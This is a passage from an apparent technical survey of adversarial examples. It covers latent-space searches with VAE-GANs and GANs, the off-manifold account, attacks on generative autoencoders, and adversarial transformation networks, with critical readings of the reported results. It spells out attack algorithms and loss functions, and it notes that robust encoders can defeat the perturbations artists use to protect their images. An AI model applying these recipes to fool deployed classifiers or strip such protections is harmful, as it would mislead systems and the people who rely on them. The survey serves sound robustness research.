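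The class-specific models are meant to keep an image's true label from changing. To test what happens without them, Stutz and colleagues also trained one VAE-GAN on all classes together and reduced the budget to η = 0.1. Some of the resulting images still crossed into another class, so the classifier's new label for them may have been correct. Brown and colleagues' theorem on the gaps between classes would predict such crossings.

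Even a class-specific decoder can generate images unlike real members of its class. On FONTS, where the true manifold is known, a learned VAE-GAN produced a misshapen A that was not on it. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold examples did not look realistic.

### Distance from the manifold

FONTS permits a direct test of whether regular adversarial examples leave the manifold. Given a perturbed image x̃, Stutz and colleagues searched for the nearest image that the true decoder can produce:

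π(x̃) = dec(z̃), where z̃ minimises ‖dec(z) − x̃‖₂

"Finding Misclassified Images by Searching Latent Spaces" keeps the letter and typeface fixed and runs 100 rounds of Adam over the transformation to find π(x̃), the point on the manifold nearest to x̃. The distance ‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂ measures how far x̃ lies from the manifold. For 4,377 regular adversarial examples, the nearest point was almost always the original test image, so the distance was about equal to the length of the perturbation. This implies the perturbation left the manifold at nearly a right angle. If much of it had run along the manifold, some other image would have been nearer than the original.

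EMNIST has no exact decoder, so they approximated the manifold around each test image with a flat space through the image, spanned by the directions to its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from this space to the 3,837 regular adversarial examples was again about equal to the size of their perturbations. The 667 on-manifold examples were clearly closer to the space.

Random noise would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, because a random direction in 784 dimensions has, on average, only 50/784 (about 6%) of its squared length inside a given 50-dimensional space. So although the test shows that regular adversarial examples are off the manifold, it does not show that attacks favour off-manifold directions more than chance would.

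*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* compares on-manifold and off-manifold directions by running PGD on CIFAR-10 and projecting each step either onto a local linear approximation of the manifold or off it. The off-manifold examples were much closer to the test image than the on-manifold ones, and only slightly further from it than those found by unrestricted PGD. Part of the difference between the on-manifold and off-manifold results is probably due to there being far more directions off the manifold than along it.

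### On-manifold errors as generalisation errors

Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as a misclassified image that the data distribution could produce, with its true label intact. They conclude that the mistake is a generalisation error, like a mistake on any unseen test image. On this view, robustness on the manifold is good generalisation, and robustness to regular adversarial examples is a largely separate property.

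They tested this by varying the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks at each size. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. The success rate of regular attacks barely changed with test error, except for adversarially trained networks. The pattern also appeared with L2 attacks, with fully connected networks and with two larger convolutional designs.

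The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the VAE-GANs' images not being close enough to real generalisation errors. On CelebA, success rates still fell as the classifier improved, even though most of the adversarial faces were unrealistic. The relationship also held with the class-agnostic VAE-GANs, although the true label of some of their examples had changed.

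In the CelebA and class-agnostic results, success rates track test error even for unrealistic faces and for digits that now belong to another class, so the correlation cannot establish that the examples are generalisation errors. A simpler explanation is that more training data improves a classifier on many kinds of images. The claim rests on the definition, which an image meets only if the decoder is faithful. The claim is most secure on FONTS with the true decoder, which is faithful by construction.

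Another difficulty is that test error and the on-manifold success rate measure different things. Test error is the share of typical images that the classifier gets wrong. The on-manifold success rate is the share of images from which a search can reach at least one error within the budget. In principle, test error can be close to zero while the on-manifold success rate is high.

### Adversarial Spheres

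*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of this on another dataset with a known manifold. The data are points on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. According to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019), the radii are 1.0 and 1.3, and one of the trained networks made no errors on 20 million random points. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) recounts that in more than 60 dimensions, an optimiser could still find points on one of the spheres that the network confidently misclassified. The search changed the point directly and projected it back onto the sphere, without using a latent code.

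Gilmer and colleagues explain the result by the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, on which even a tiny set of errors is close to most other points. The arrangement that keeps errors furthest from everything else is a single round cap, so the cap gives a worst case to calculate with. Suppose the errors cover one ten-millionth of a sphere of radius 1:

- In 500 dimensions, at least half of all points lie within about 0.23 of an error. Two random points are typically 1.41 apart.
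- In 10 dimensions, the corresponding distance is about 1.26, so most points can be far from any error.

The trained networks came close to this theoretical optimum. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, for this dataset, the only way to make a network much more robust is to reduce its test error. This supports the link between on-manifold robustness and generalisation, although the remaining error may be too rare for any ordinary test set to detect.

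The spheres are limited in what they can explain about images, because a sphere has only one dimension fewer than the space around it, while the VAE-GANs for handwritten digits describe a 10-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. On a surface with so few dimensions, the geometry does not guarantee that rare errors lie near most images. If a latent attack often succeeds there, the errors must be more common than on the spheres, or closer to the data than a single cap would be.

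The weakness also comes from the networks rather than the task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on the distances between data points yields a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. Giving each point the label of its nearest training point fails, however, because with radii of 1.0 and 1.3, a point on the outer sphere is typically about 1.84 from another outer point but only 1.64 from an inner one.

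### Later work on the off-manifold account

Later papers mostly accept that regular adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but disagree about how much this explains. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) concludes that on-manifold examples are also powerful, and that ordinary adversarial training neglects them because it focuses on off-manifold directions.

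Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, shift attention from the data to the classifier. They collect the images to which a network gives a probability above 0.9 for one class, such as "cat", and call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

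d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where each λⱼ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d is 3.

For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robustness, the dimension d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. The images that this network confidently classifies as cats therefore extend in almost every direction of pixel space, so nearly any image has one nearby. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the dimension was as high for a prompt of random letters as for meaningful prompts.

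On this account, leaving the manifold works so well because the classifier gives confident labels almost everywhere off it. However, the evidence across the 18 networks is a correlation. Random noise also already varies in every direction, so a high dimension partly reflects how little the noise had to change before the network became confident. The account also does not explain errors on the manifold, where the images look like ordinary members of their class.

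*GeoDetect* (2026) finds a similar geometry in the hidden embeddings of vision-language models rather than in pixels. Attacked images had more of their embedding in directions that clean images rarely use. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) applies the off-manifold account to transfer. It argues that pixel attacks drift into regions where the surrogate behaves in ways specific to that network, so it pulls each intermediate image back toward the manifold, often by resizing the image or reducing its bit depth. These operations suppress fine noise whether or not the result lies on any manifold, so better transfer would be only indirect evidence for the geometric explanation.

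### Attacks on the generative model

All the latent attacks above use the VAE-GAN as a tool to attack a classifier. Other work attacks the generative model itself, and the two kinds of attack are easy to confuse because both involve latent codes.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagine a sender who compresses an image into a latent code and a receiver who decodes it. The attacker slightly alters the image before the sender encodes it, so that the receiver sees something else. The most effective of their three methods starts from the code z_t of a target image and looks for an altered input x\* that minimises

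λ‖x − x\*‖ + ‖z_t − enc(x\*)‖₂

The first term keeps x\* close to the original, and the second pulls its code toward the target's. On photographs of house numbers, the VAE-GAN turned about 85 of 100 altered images into convincing zeros. When Kos and colleagues matched the decoded images instead of the codes, that fell to about 5 of 100. Some of the alterations were noticeable. Of the 12 altered examples shown, two already looked like zeros and two more could be read as either the original digit or a zero.

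A misclassified code does not always decode to the class that the classifier predicts. For another method, they trained a classifier on the codes of MNIST digits and altered images until it gave the target label, which it did almost every time. But when the target was 4, none of the reconstructions were classified as a 4 when encoded again, and most looked like a 5.

*LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017) changes the code, rather than the image, on its way from sender to receiver. The attack was tested on a VAE without a discriminator, trained on CelebA faces. The attacker learns a single list of numbers, Δz, to use on every code, adding it to make a face smile or subtracting it to remove a smile. The attacker trains Δz to flip the label that a classifier gives the decoded face, with a penalty on its norm to keep it small. Larsen and colleagues used similar arithmetic to add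 eyeglasses to a face.

In one version of the attack, a separate classifier gave the altered faces an average confidence of 0.98 for "smile", compared with 0.79 for reconstructions of faces that were already smiling. Creswell and colleagues note that this higher confidence could reveal the tampering. In most cases the decoded face does smile, so the classifier labels it correctly. The receiver gets a falsified image, but because the label is correct, the image is not an adversarial example for the classifier under any of the usual definitions.

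Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, also attacked codes directly, using PGD to make the decoded image as different as possible from the original reconstruction. On MNIST, with ten-number codes and changes of Euclidean length up to 1, stronger attacks produced visibly degraded and different digits. Stutz and colleagues allowed a similar maximum length, 0.95. The models differ, and Lu and Chen's attack was designed to damage the image, but their result is still a reason to check the decoded images, since a modest change to a code can produce a bad image. They also found that autoencoders with a deterministic encoder were more robust than VAEs, and that adversarial training on latent codes improved the VAEs.

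### The autoencoders inside diffusion systems

The autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion closely resembles a VAE-GAN, because its training combines reconstruction losses, a discriminator and a KL penalty. The weakness that Kos and colleagues found in 2017 persists there. Tools such as PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze exploit it by adding faint perturbations to pictures so that generators encode them wrongly and fail to edit or imitate them.

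Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, tried to remove this weakness with adversarial training. At each step, they used ten rounds of PGD to change each pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, making the decoded image as different as possible from the original. They then updated the encoder to reduce that difference. They also penalized changes to the codes of clean images and left the decoder unchanged, so the existing diffusion model could still use the codes. The training took about seven hours on four graphics cards.

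To measure the effect, they had a generator edit 100 images with and without each protective perturbation and compared the two sets of results. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike:

| Perturbation | Original encoder | Adversarially trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

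Reconstructions of clean images also improved on most measures, although the LPIPS distance on ImageNet rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16. The Fréchet distance is noisy with only 100 images, but it dropped by a large amount for PhotoGuard and Mist. Artists and photographers use such perturbations to protect their work, so a more robust encoder also undoes that protection. Existing tools were not designed to defeat an encoder trained this way, so the figures may overstate how well it would resist an attack designed for it.

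## How is a GAN's latent space searched for misclassified images?

A GAN has no encoder, so an attacker who starts from a real image must first find its latent code. Starting from a random code avoids this step, but then there is no original image to supply the correct label. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) started from real images in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, while Song and colleagues started from random codes.

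### Inverting the generator

Zhao, Dua and Singh first trained a Wasserstein GAN, a version whose discriminator returns a score instead of a probability, which makes training more stable. They then trained a separate network, the inverter I, to map images back to codes for the generator G. The inverter minimises

E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + E‖z − I(G(z))‖

where the first average is over real images x and the second over random codes z. The first term is large when the generator, given the inverter's code, fails to reproduce the real image. The second is large when the inverter, given a generated image, fails to recover the code behind it. Without the second term, the inverter could assign real images to codes far outside the range on which the generator trained, and small changes to such codes might decode to anything.

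Finding a code for an image in an already trained GAN is called GAN inversion. *GAN Inversion* (2021), a survey, excludes encoders trained jointly with the generator and discriminator, such as a VAE-GAN's. There are three ways to do it. A trained encoder finds the code in one pass through a network. Optimisation adjusts each image's code by gradient descent until the generator reproduces the image. According to *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022), this typically gives lower distortion than an encoder but takes much longer. Hybrid methods start from the encoder's code and optimise it. *Image Inversion* (2025) still sorts the GAN methods into these three groups. Zhao and colleagues used an encoder, and noted that fine-tuning its codes gave better adversarial examples.

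### The two search algorithms

Given an image x, they look for the nearest code that changes the classifier's prediction:

x\* = G(z\*), where z\* minimises ‖z̃ − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

The condition compares two predictions and doesn't use the true label, so the method works on unlabelled images. However, if the classifier was already wrong about x, the changed prediction may be correct.

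The simpler algorithm, iterative stochastic search, examines widening rings around the starting code:

1. Compute z′ = I(x) and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random changes with lengths between r and r + Δr.
3. Add each change to z′, generate the image and query the classifier.
4. If any prediction differs from f(x), return the image whose code is closest to z′.
5. Otherwise, increase r by Δr and return to step 2.

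For images, Zhao and colleagues used N = 5,000 and Δr = 0.01. Against LeNet, an early convolutional network, the adversarial codes for MNIST digits were on average 1.61 away from the starting point. At these settings, a search that ends at that distance covers about 160 rings and makes about 800,000 queries.

Hybrid shrinking search starts wide and works inwards:

1. Set an outer radius r and an inner radius l = 0.
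2. Draw N changes with lengths between l and r, and query the classifier on each image.
3. If any prediction changes, keep the closest code, set r to its distance and reset l to 0. If none does, move l halfway towards r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until r and l are less than Δr apart.
5. Search the ring of width Δr just inside r. If it contains an adversarial code, keep the closest one and set r to its distance. If it is empty, move one ring inwards.
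6. Stop after a fixed number of empty rings in a row, or on reaching the centre.

The wide early samples cover the space thinly and can miss a nearby error, so the last two steps go back over the inner rings. This search was about four times faster and gave similar results.

Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the nearest error. The distance to the error it finds is only an upper bound, and the nearest error may be much closer. The MNIST codes had 64 dimensions, and in a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to the direction of the nearest error. If the classifier's decision boundary were flat and lay at distance d, 5,000 draws per ring would usually miss it until the radius reached about 2d.

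### What the ring search found

The MNIST targets were LeNet, with 98.71% test accuracy, and a random forest of five decision trees, with 90.45%. A random forest has no gradients, so neither FGSM nor PGD applies to it directly. The ring search can target it because the search needs only predictions, which is the main benefit of working in a black-box setting. The changes to the images were visible and usually easy to describe. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3.

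Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to tell churches from towers in 64-by-64-pixel photographs, but it reached only 71.3% accuracy. To change its label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. In the last case the new label is arguably correct, since the new picture contains a tower.

For text, they used an autoencoder that turns sentences into continuous codes, with a generator and an inverter working on those codes. They tested classifiers on textual entailment, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The search changed only the hypothesis. With the premise "The man walks among the large trees", the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral. When the search changed it to "The man is lost in a bed", the most accurate of three classifiers switched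 to "contradiction", though most readers would probably agree with that label. They also searched for faults in the October 2017 version of Google Translate, using only its public interface, and found English sentences whose German translations left out a verb such as "eating".

Their main quantitative claim is that more accurate classifiers need larger latent changes:

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Average latent distance |
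|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 images | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 |
| MNIST, 100 images | LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 |
| Entailment, 1,260 sentences | Averaged word embeddings | 62.04% | 0.12 |
| Entailment, 1,260 sentences | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 |
| Entailment, 1,260 sentences | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 |

Accuracy and distance also rose together across 80 MNIST classifiers that differed in size, regularisation and amount of training data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distance can be used to evaluate a classifier without labelled data. That seems reasonable for ranking similar networks but can't hold in general. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have an infinite distance, because its prediction would never change, but an accuracy of only about 10% on MNIST.

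A larger distance also makes it more likely that the true label has changed. They acknowledge that this happened in some cases. Their pilot study with people did not measure how often, because it asked whether the digits looked handwritten and not which digits they were. A 5 that had turned into a convincing 3 would still look handwritten. The study used 20 originals and collected 13 responses per question. Participants judged that 88% of the adversarial digits for the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those for LeNet, and they judged the random forest's digits closer to the original 87% of the time.

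### Searching from a random code

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), in which the generator g(z, y) takes a code z and a class y, and a second network c learns to predict the class of both real and generated images. To make an image that people read as the source class but the target classifier f reads as another class, the target, the attack minimises

ℒ = ℒ₀ + λ₁ℒ₁ + λ₂ℒ₂

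over the code z. The three terms are:

- ℒ₀ = −log f(target | g(z, source))
- ℒ₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − η, 0)
- ℒ₂ = −log c(source | g(z, source))

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label.

The second term keeps the code near a random starting code z⁰, and m is the number of values in the code. Each value can move up to η from its starting point without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the distance, so η is a soft limit. This term lets different starting codes lead to different images, because without it the search might converge on the same image for each class every time.

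The third term rises when the auxiliary classifier no longer assigns the image to the source class. It is meant to stop the search from succeeding trivially by turning a 3 into a real 8. This works only if the auxiliary and target classifiers make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues hypothesize. They set λ₂ to zero in every MNIST experiment, so only the generator's class input and the limit on the code protected the label there. On the other two datasets, λ₂ was 100.

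The attack draws a starting code, takes 100 to 500 gradient steps depending on the experiment, and keeps the image if the classifier gives it the intended wrong label. Otherwise, the attack starts again with a new code.

A noise-augmented version adds a small pixel-space perturbation to the generated image:

g(z, y) + ε · tanh(τ)

The attack optimises z together with τ, which has one number per pixel value. It adds the noise ε·tanh(τ) to the generated image, and because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value changes by more than ε. The noise adds fine detail that the generator cannot produce. With test images in place of the generator's output, the method would be close to an ordinary PGD attack.

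### Human labels and certified classifiers

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied the true labels. Five workers saw each image and chose a class, or "N/A" if the image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class, and the majority vote decided the label. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the dataset's labels. The adversarial images were harder to label, and all five workers agreed on only around half of them, depending on the dataset. Song and colleagues chose digits and the gender of faces because these labels are less ambiguous than those of Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10.

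The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier, the attack made 1,000 untargeted images per digit, without added noise. The workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of the images against the first classifier and 88.8% against the second. The certificates guaranteed that no pixel attack with ε = 0.1 could succeed on more than 35.0% and 5.8% of images, respectively. (The paper ties these limits to the training set in one place and to the test set in another.)

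The certificates cover only images within 0.1 of an image in the dataset, so these results do not contradict them. Any generated 7 that the classifier misclassifies must lie outside the certified regions around correctly classified 7s.

The percentages also have different denominators. The 5.8% is a limit on the share of dataset images that an attack could flip. The 88.8% is the share of generated images that kept their intended label, out of those where the classifier disagreed with that label. It is not an attack success rate as Stutz and colleagues define it, because it leaves out the starting codes from which the search failed.

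Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the generator to be right in most such cases. For a random linear map with independent, bounded weights, the bound on the average change in each output grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs, so a small change to the code should disturb the classifier more than the generator. But the weights of trained networks are not independent, and an optimiser searches for unusual codes rather than typical ones, so the human labels are much better evidence than the theorem. By those labels, the generator's reliability depended on the digit. Workers confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images for the digit 1 against the two classifiers, compared with 81% to 97% for every other digit.

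A pixel attack can reach similar success rates if ε is large enough. PGD succeeded on 86.0% and 83.5% of images against the same two classifiers, with ε = 0.31 and ε = 0.2. People shown one of these images beside a real digit picked out the altered one 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. They picked out the GAN images less often, 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, but still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

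### Adversarially trained classifiers and transfer

The next targets were classifiers that had undergone adversarial training against PGD. On MNIST, this was the network of Mądry and colleagues. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and on CelebA, Song and colleagues trained their own. They made 100 targeted images for each pair of source and target classes:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success of PGD | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
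|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD attacks were untargeted and started from dataset images, so the PGD column shows only that the defences worked against the attack they were built for. The two latent columns again give the share of misclassified images for which the workers confirmed the intended label. Noise improved the results on SVHN but worsened them on CelebA.

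To measure transfer, they gave other classifiers the MNIST images that the workers had confirmed. Without noise, the images transferred poorly. A copy of the target network without adversarial training still classified 95.1% of them correctly, and two networks of another design classified 92.7% and 93.7% correctly. The certified classifiers did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%. With noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, accuracy ranged from 63.0% to 84.9%. The other networks' good results suggest that the workers' labels were right and that most of the errors were specific to the attacked network, not caused by digits that are hard for classifiers in general.

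### Larger generators and features people can describe

StyleGAN, a later family of generators, produces larger, photorealistic images of faces and has more than one latent space. An eight-layer network turns the code z into an intermediate code w, which controls the image's style at each scale. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) changes the style and noise inputs directly by following the classifier's gradient. Untargeted attacks usually took 2 to 10 steps, and targeted ones 3 to 15. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) searches StyleGAN2's latent space without gradients.

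The choice of latent space may affect how easy it is to find errors. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) plotted the latent codes of generated images in two dimensions. In the input space, misclassified images did not separate clearly from correctly classified ones. Each number in the later style space tends to control a single visual attribute, which makes it easier to say what the failures have in common.

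In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the generator BigGAN. They mainly changed the outputs of BigGAN's inner layers instead of its input code. The remaining layers turn these outputs into an image, so the outputs act as a much longer latent code. Their most successful attack generates a square patch covering one-sixteenth of a photograph. Another changes one region of a generated image by replacing part of an inner layer's output, and a third cuts out the changed region for use on other photographs.

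Each attack looks for one change δ that works on many images:

minimise over δ the average over x, t and l of [ℒ(f(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + R]

A(x, δ, t, l) is the source image x with the new feature at location l, after a random transformation t such as blurring or rotation. Because the attacker doesn't control x, t or l, the feature has to work across different images, transformations and locations. The penalty R discourages high-frequency patterns. It can also include three terms that disguise the feature by favoring ones that BigGAN's discriminator rates as realistic, that a second classifier confidently assigns to some class, and that don't look like the target class. Most of the photograph is unchanged, so its true label is less in doubt than when the generator draws the whole image.

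Casper and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. As a baseline, they used shrunken photographs of the target class as patches. ResNet-50's average confidence in the target class was then 0.0024. The generated patches did far better, and of seven variants, patches optimised pixel by pixel without a generator were the least effective. The researchers then made 100 disguised patches, printed the best ten and photographed each beside nine objects. Average confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318, so some printed patches worked well and others hardly at all. Some attacks developed on a group of other networks also worked on ResNet-50, but many failed.

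The disguises were also imperfect. One patch made to be classified as "pufferfish" clearly depicted a crane, but its colours and patterning resembled a pufferfish's, and these features could dominate when the patch was small.

The larger aim was to learn what the classifier had wrongly associated with a class. Patches that made ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies contained colourful balls, but the network might have been responding either to the balls or to some pattern that people overlook. To find out, Casper and colleagues pasted natural objects with the same visible feature into photographs. Adding a traffic light to one photograph changed the classification from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. The traffic light contained no optimised pixels, so this result supports the explanation that the colourful balls caused the error. It is a proof of concept, however, since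 they tried up to ten natural objects for most of these attacks and displayed the six images out of 50 on which the chosen object worked best. A later benchmark of bug-finding tools, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), includes this method and a new variant that fine-tunes the generator itself.

### Choosing a search method and a starting point

A gradient gives the effect of every number in the code at once, so Song and colleagues needed at most 500 steps per start, while the ring search may need hundreds of thousands of queries. But gradient search requires the classifier's weights, and it can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, which Song and colleagues address simply by restarting. Random search has neither problem and works on any classifier that returns a label, but the number of queries it needs rises steeply with the length of the code.

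Evolutionary search is a compromise that needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, begin with a population of random codes for a GAN that takes the class as an input. In each generation they select the codes with the highest scores, recombine parts of them and add random mutations. Their more successful score, for an image intended to show class k, is

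1 − (p₁ − p₂) + 1 − pₖ

where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and pₖ is its probability for the intended class. On MNIST, 35% of 1.5 million generated images counted as attacks. On CIFAR-10 the success rate reached 75%.

This score is higher for an even split between the right class and a wrong one (1.5) than for a confident wrong answer (about 1). Nesmachnow and Toutouh also count an image as an attack if the top two classes are nearly tied. They require that people still classify the images correctly, but a search for near-ties will tend to find digits that are ambiguous to people too. The 35% is therefore hard to compare with Song and colleagues' figures, which count only images whose label the workers confirmed.

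Starting from a real image gives the attacker a label, a before-and-after pair that shows what changed, and a distance to report. However, the inverter introduces errors, and the search stays near existing images. Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020), in *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, favour starting from real images, arguing that GAN attacks from random codes have no reference point and so must search exhaustively. They use a variational autoencoder and report success on about 50% of MNIST test images, 46% of CelebA images and 80% of SVHN images. Their argument seems overstated, since the second loss term of Song and colleagues also confines each search to a small neighbourhood. Their table also swaps the SVHN and CelebA figures in the PGD results taken from Song and colleagues.

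Starting from random codes removes the inversion step and gives an unlimited supply of images of any class the generator can produce. However, the search does not cause all the errors found this way, because even an accurate classifier mislabels some ordinary images, and an attack that keeps drawing new codes will sometimes start with one of these.

All of these methods look for individual failures, and even a large collection of those may not represent where a classifier fails. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) instead describes a method for mapping whole regions of failure, which is not specific to GANs. It fits a statistical model to the results of past queries, then makes new queries both along the predicted edges of the failing regions and inside them. A second model, fitted to the first one's errors, corrects its predictions. In a test on a 100-dimensional mathematical function,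 where the failing region was known and filled 5% of the space, the corrected model identified 22.8% of that region after 650 queries. Without the correction, the figure was 9.2%, though fewer of the flagged points were false alarms. The GAN codes in these studies also have about 100 dimensions, so fully mapping a classifier's errors in such a space would probably take many more than 650 queries.

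## Do networks trained to output adversarial images search a latent space?

Most networks trained to output adversarial images do not search a latent space, although the literature sometimes groups them with methods that do. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (Yüksel, Stich and colleagues, 2021) describes latent attacks as searches of a latent space for misclassified images, and cites four papers as examples. The attack by Song and colleagues fits this description because it adjusts a GAN's latent code by gradient descent. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) and *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead describe training a network that takes an image and outputs an adversarial version of it. *Auxiliary Training* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to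 train classifiers, with no latent code and no new attack.

### Searching for each image or training once

A per-image latent search looks separately, for each image, for the change ζ to its latent code that most raises the classifier's loss. Yüksel and colleagues use this kind of attack in their experiments. Their encoder and decoder are the two directions of a normalizing flow, so there is no reconstruction error at ζ = 0. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack takes three gradient steps on each image's code.

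A trained attack network g, with weights θ, solves a single problem for all images together:

minimise over θ the average over x of [attack loss on g(x; θ) + penalty for differing from x]

After training, attacking a new image takes one forward pass through g, with no gradients and no access to the classifier. The network may compress the image into a short list of numbers, but these are hidden activations, and the attack does not search for better values for them.

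Xiao and colleagues report that producing 1,000 adversarial images took more than three hours with a per-image optimisation attack, 0.06 seconds with FGSM, and less than 0.01 seconds with their trained network. These times exclude training. If training took an hour, the network would make up that time after about 330 images compared with the optimisation attack, which needs at least 10.8 seconds per image, and after at least 60 million images compared with FGSM.

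A trained network also has disadvantages compared with a search. For any single image, an ideal search with the same loss would do at least as well as the network, because the network must use one set of weights for every image. If the network's output fails, running it again gives the same result, while a search can restart from a different point. A search also uses the classifier's current gradients, whereas a trained network may stop working when the classifier changes. Baluja and Fischer allowed for this in their outline of an adversarial training scheme, which would replace any attack network that stopped succeeding with a newly trained one.

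### Adversarial Transformation Networks

An adversarial transformation network (ATN) learns by solving

minimise over θ the sum over x of [β · L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), f(x))]

The first term, L_X, measures how far the new image is from the original, for which Baluja and Fischer used the L2 distance. The second term, L_Y, depends on the classifier's outputs. The weight β determines how much similarity to the original counts. Training changes only the ATN's weights, but the gradients pass through the classifier.

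The second term can't simply reward matching outputs, because the ATN could then copy its input. So it compares the classifier's new output with an edited version of the old one. If y is the list of probabilities for the original image and t is the target class, the edited list is

r(y, t) = norm(α · max(y) for class t, and yₖ for every other class k)

where norm rescales the list to add up to 1. The experiments used α = 1.5.

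Suppose the classifier gives a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the attacker wants a "7". The function replaces 0.05 with 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.20. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". The other classes keep their order, so the ATN has less to change in the image. The original class is meant to remain a close second, since the target's probability is always 1.5 times the next highest. This doesn't require true labels, so an ATN can train on unlabelled images.

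ATNs come in two variants. A perturbation ATN computes g(x) = tanh(x + G(x)), where G is the trained part and tanh keeps every pixel value between −1 and 1. An adversarial autoencoding ATN rebuilds the whole image, as an ordinary autoencoder does, while the second loss term pushes the result towards the wrong label. The autoencoding variant looks more like a latent attack, which may be why Yüksel and colleagues listed the paper. But its training includes no prior over the inner values and never decodes random ones, so there is no reason to expect other settings of those values to decode to realistic images.

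For MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained a separate autoencoding ATN for each of the ten target digits. They tried three architectures and three values of β against a classifier with 98.6% accuracy:

| ATN architecture | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional, then fully connected | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional, then deconvolutional | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

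Each figure is the share of images that the classifier gave the target label, averaged over the ten targets. The denominator leaves out images that already had that label.

Lowering β raises the success rate because it lets the ATN change the image more. The size of the change has no fixed budget, so these success rates can't be compared with those of a PGD attack at a stated ε. The digits looked less like the originals as β fell, though most of the examples for β = 0.005 kept their shape, with darker patches in some strokes. At β = 0.010, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that the ATN could turn into an image labelled "1". They did not test whether people still read the altered digits correctly.

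In one experiment, they gave 1,000 test images to each of the ten ATNs separately, and all ten succeeded on 283. When they instead applied the ATNs in sequence, each to the previous one's output, all ten succeeded on 741. The success rate rose because little of the original digit was left; by the ninth step, most of the images were badly degraded and usually unrecognisable.

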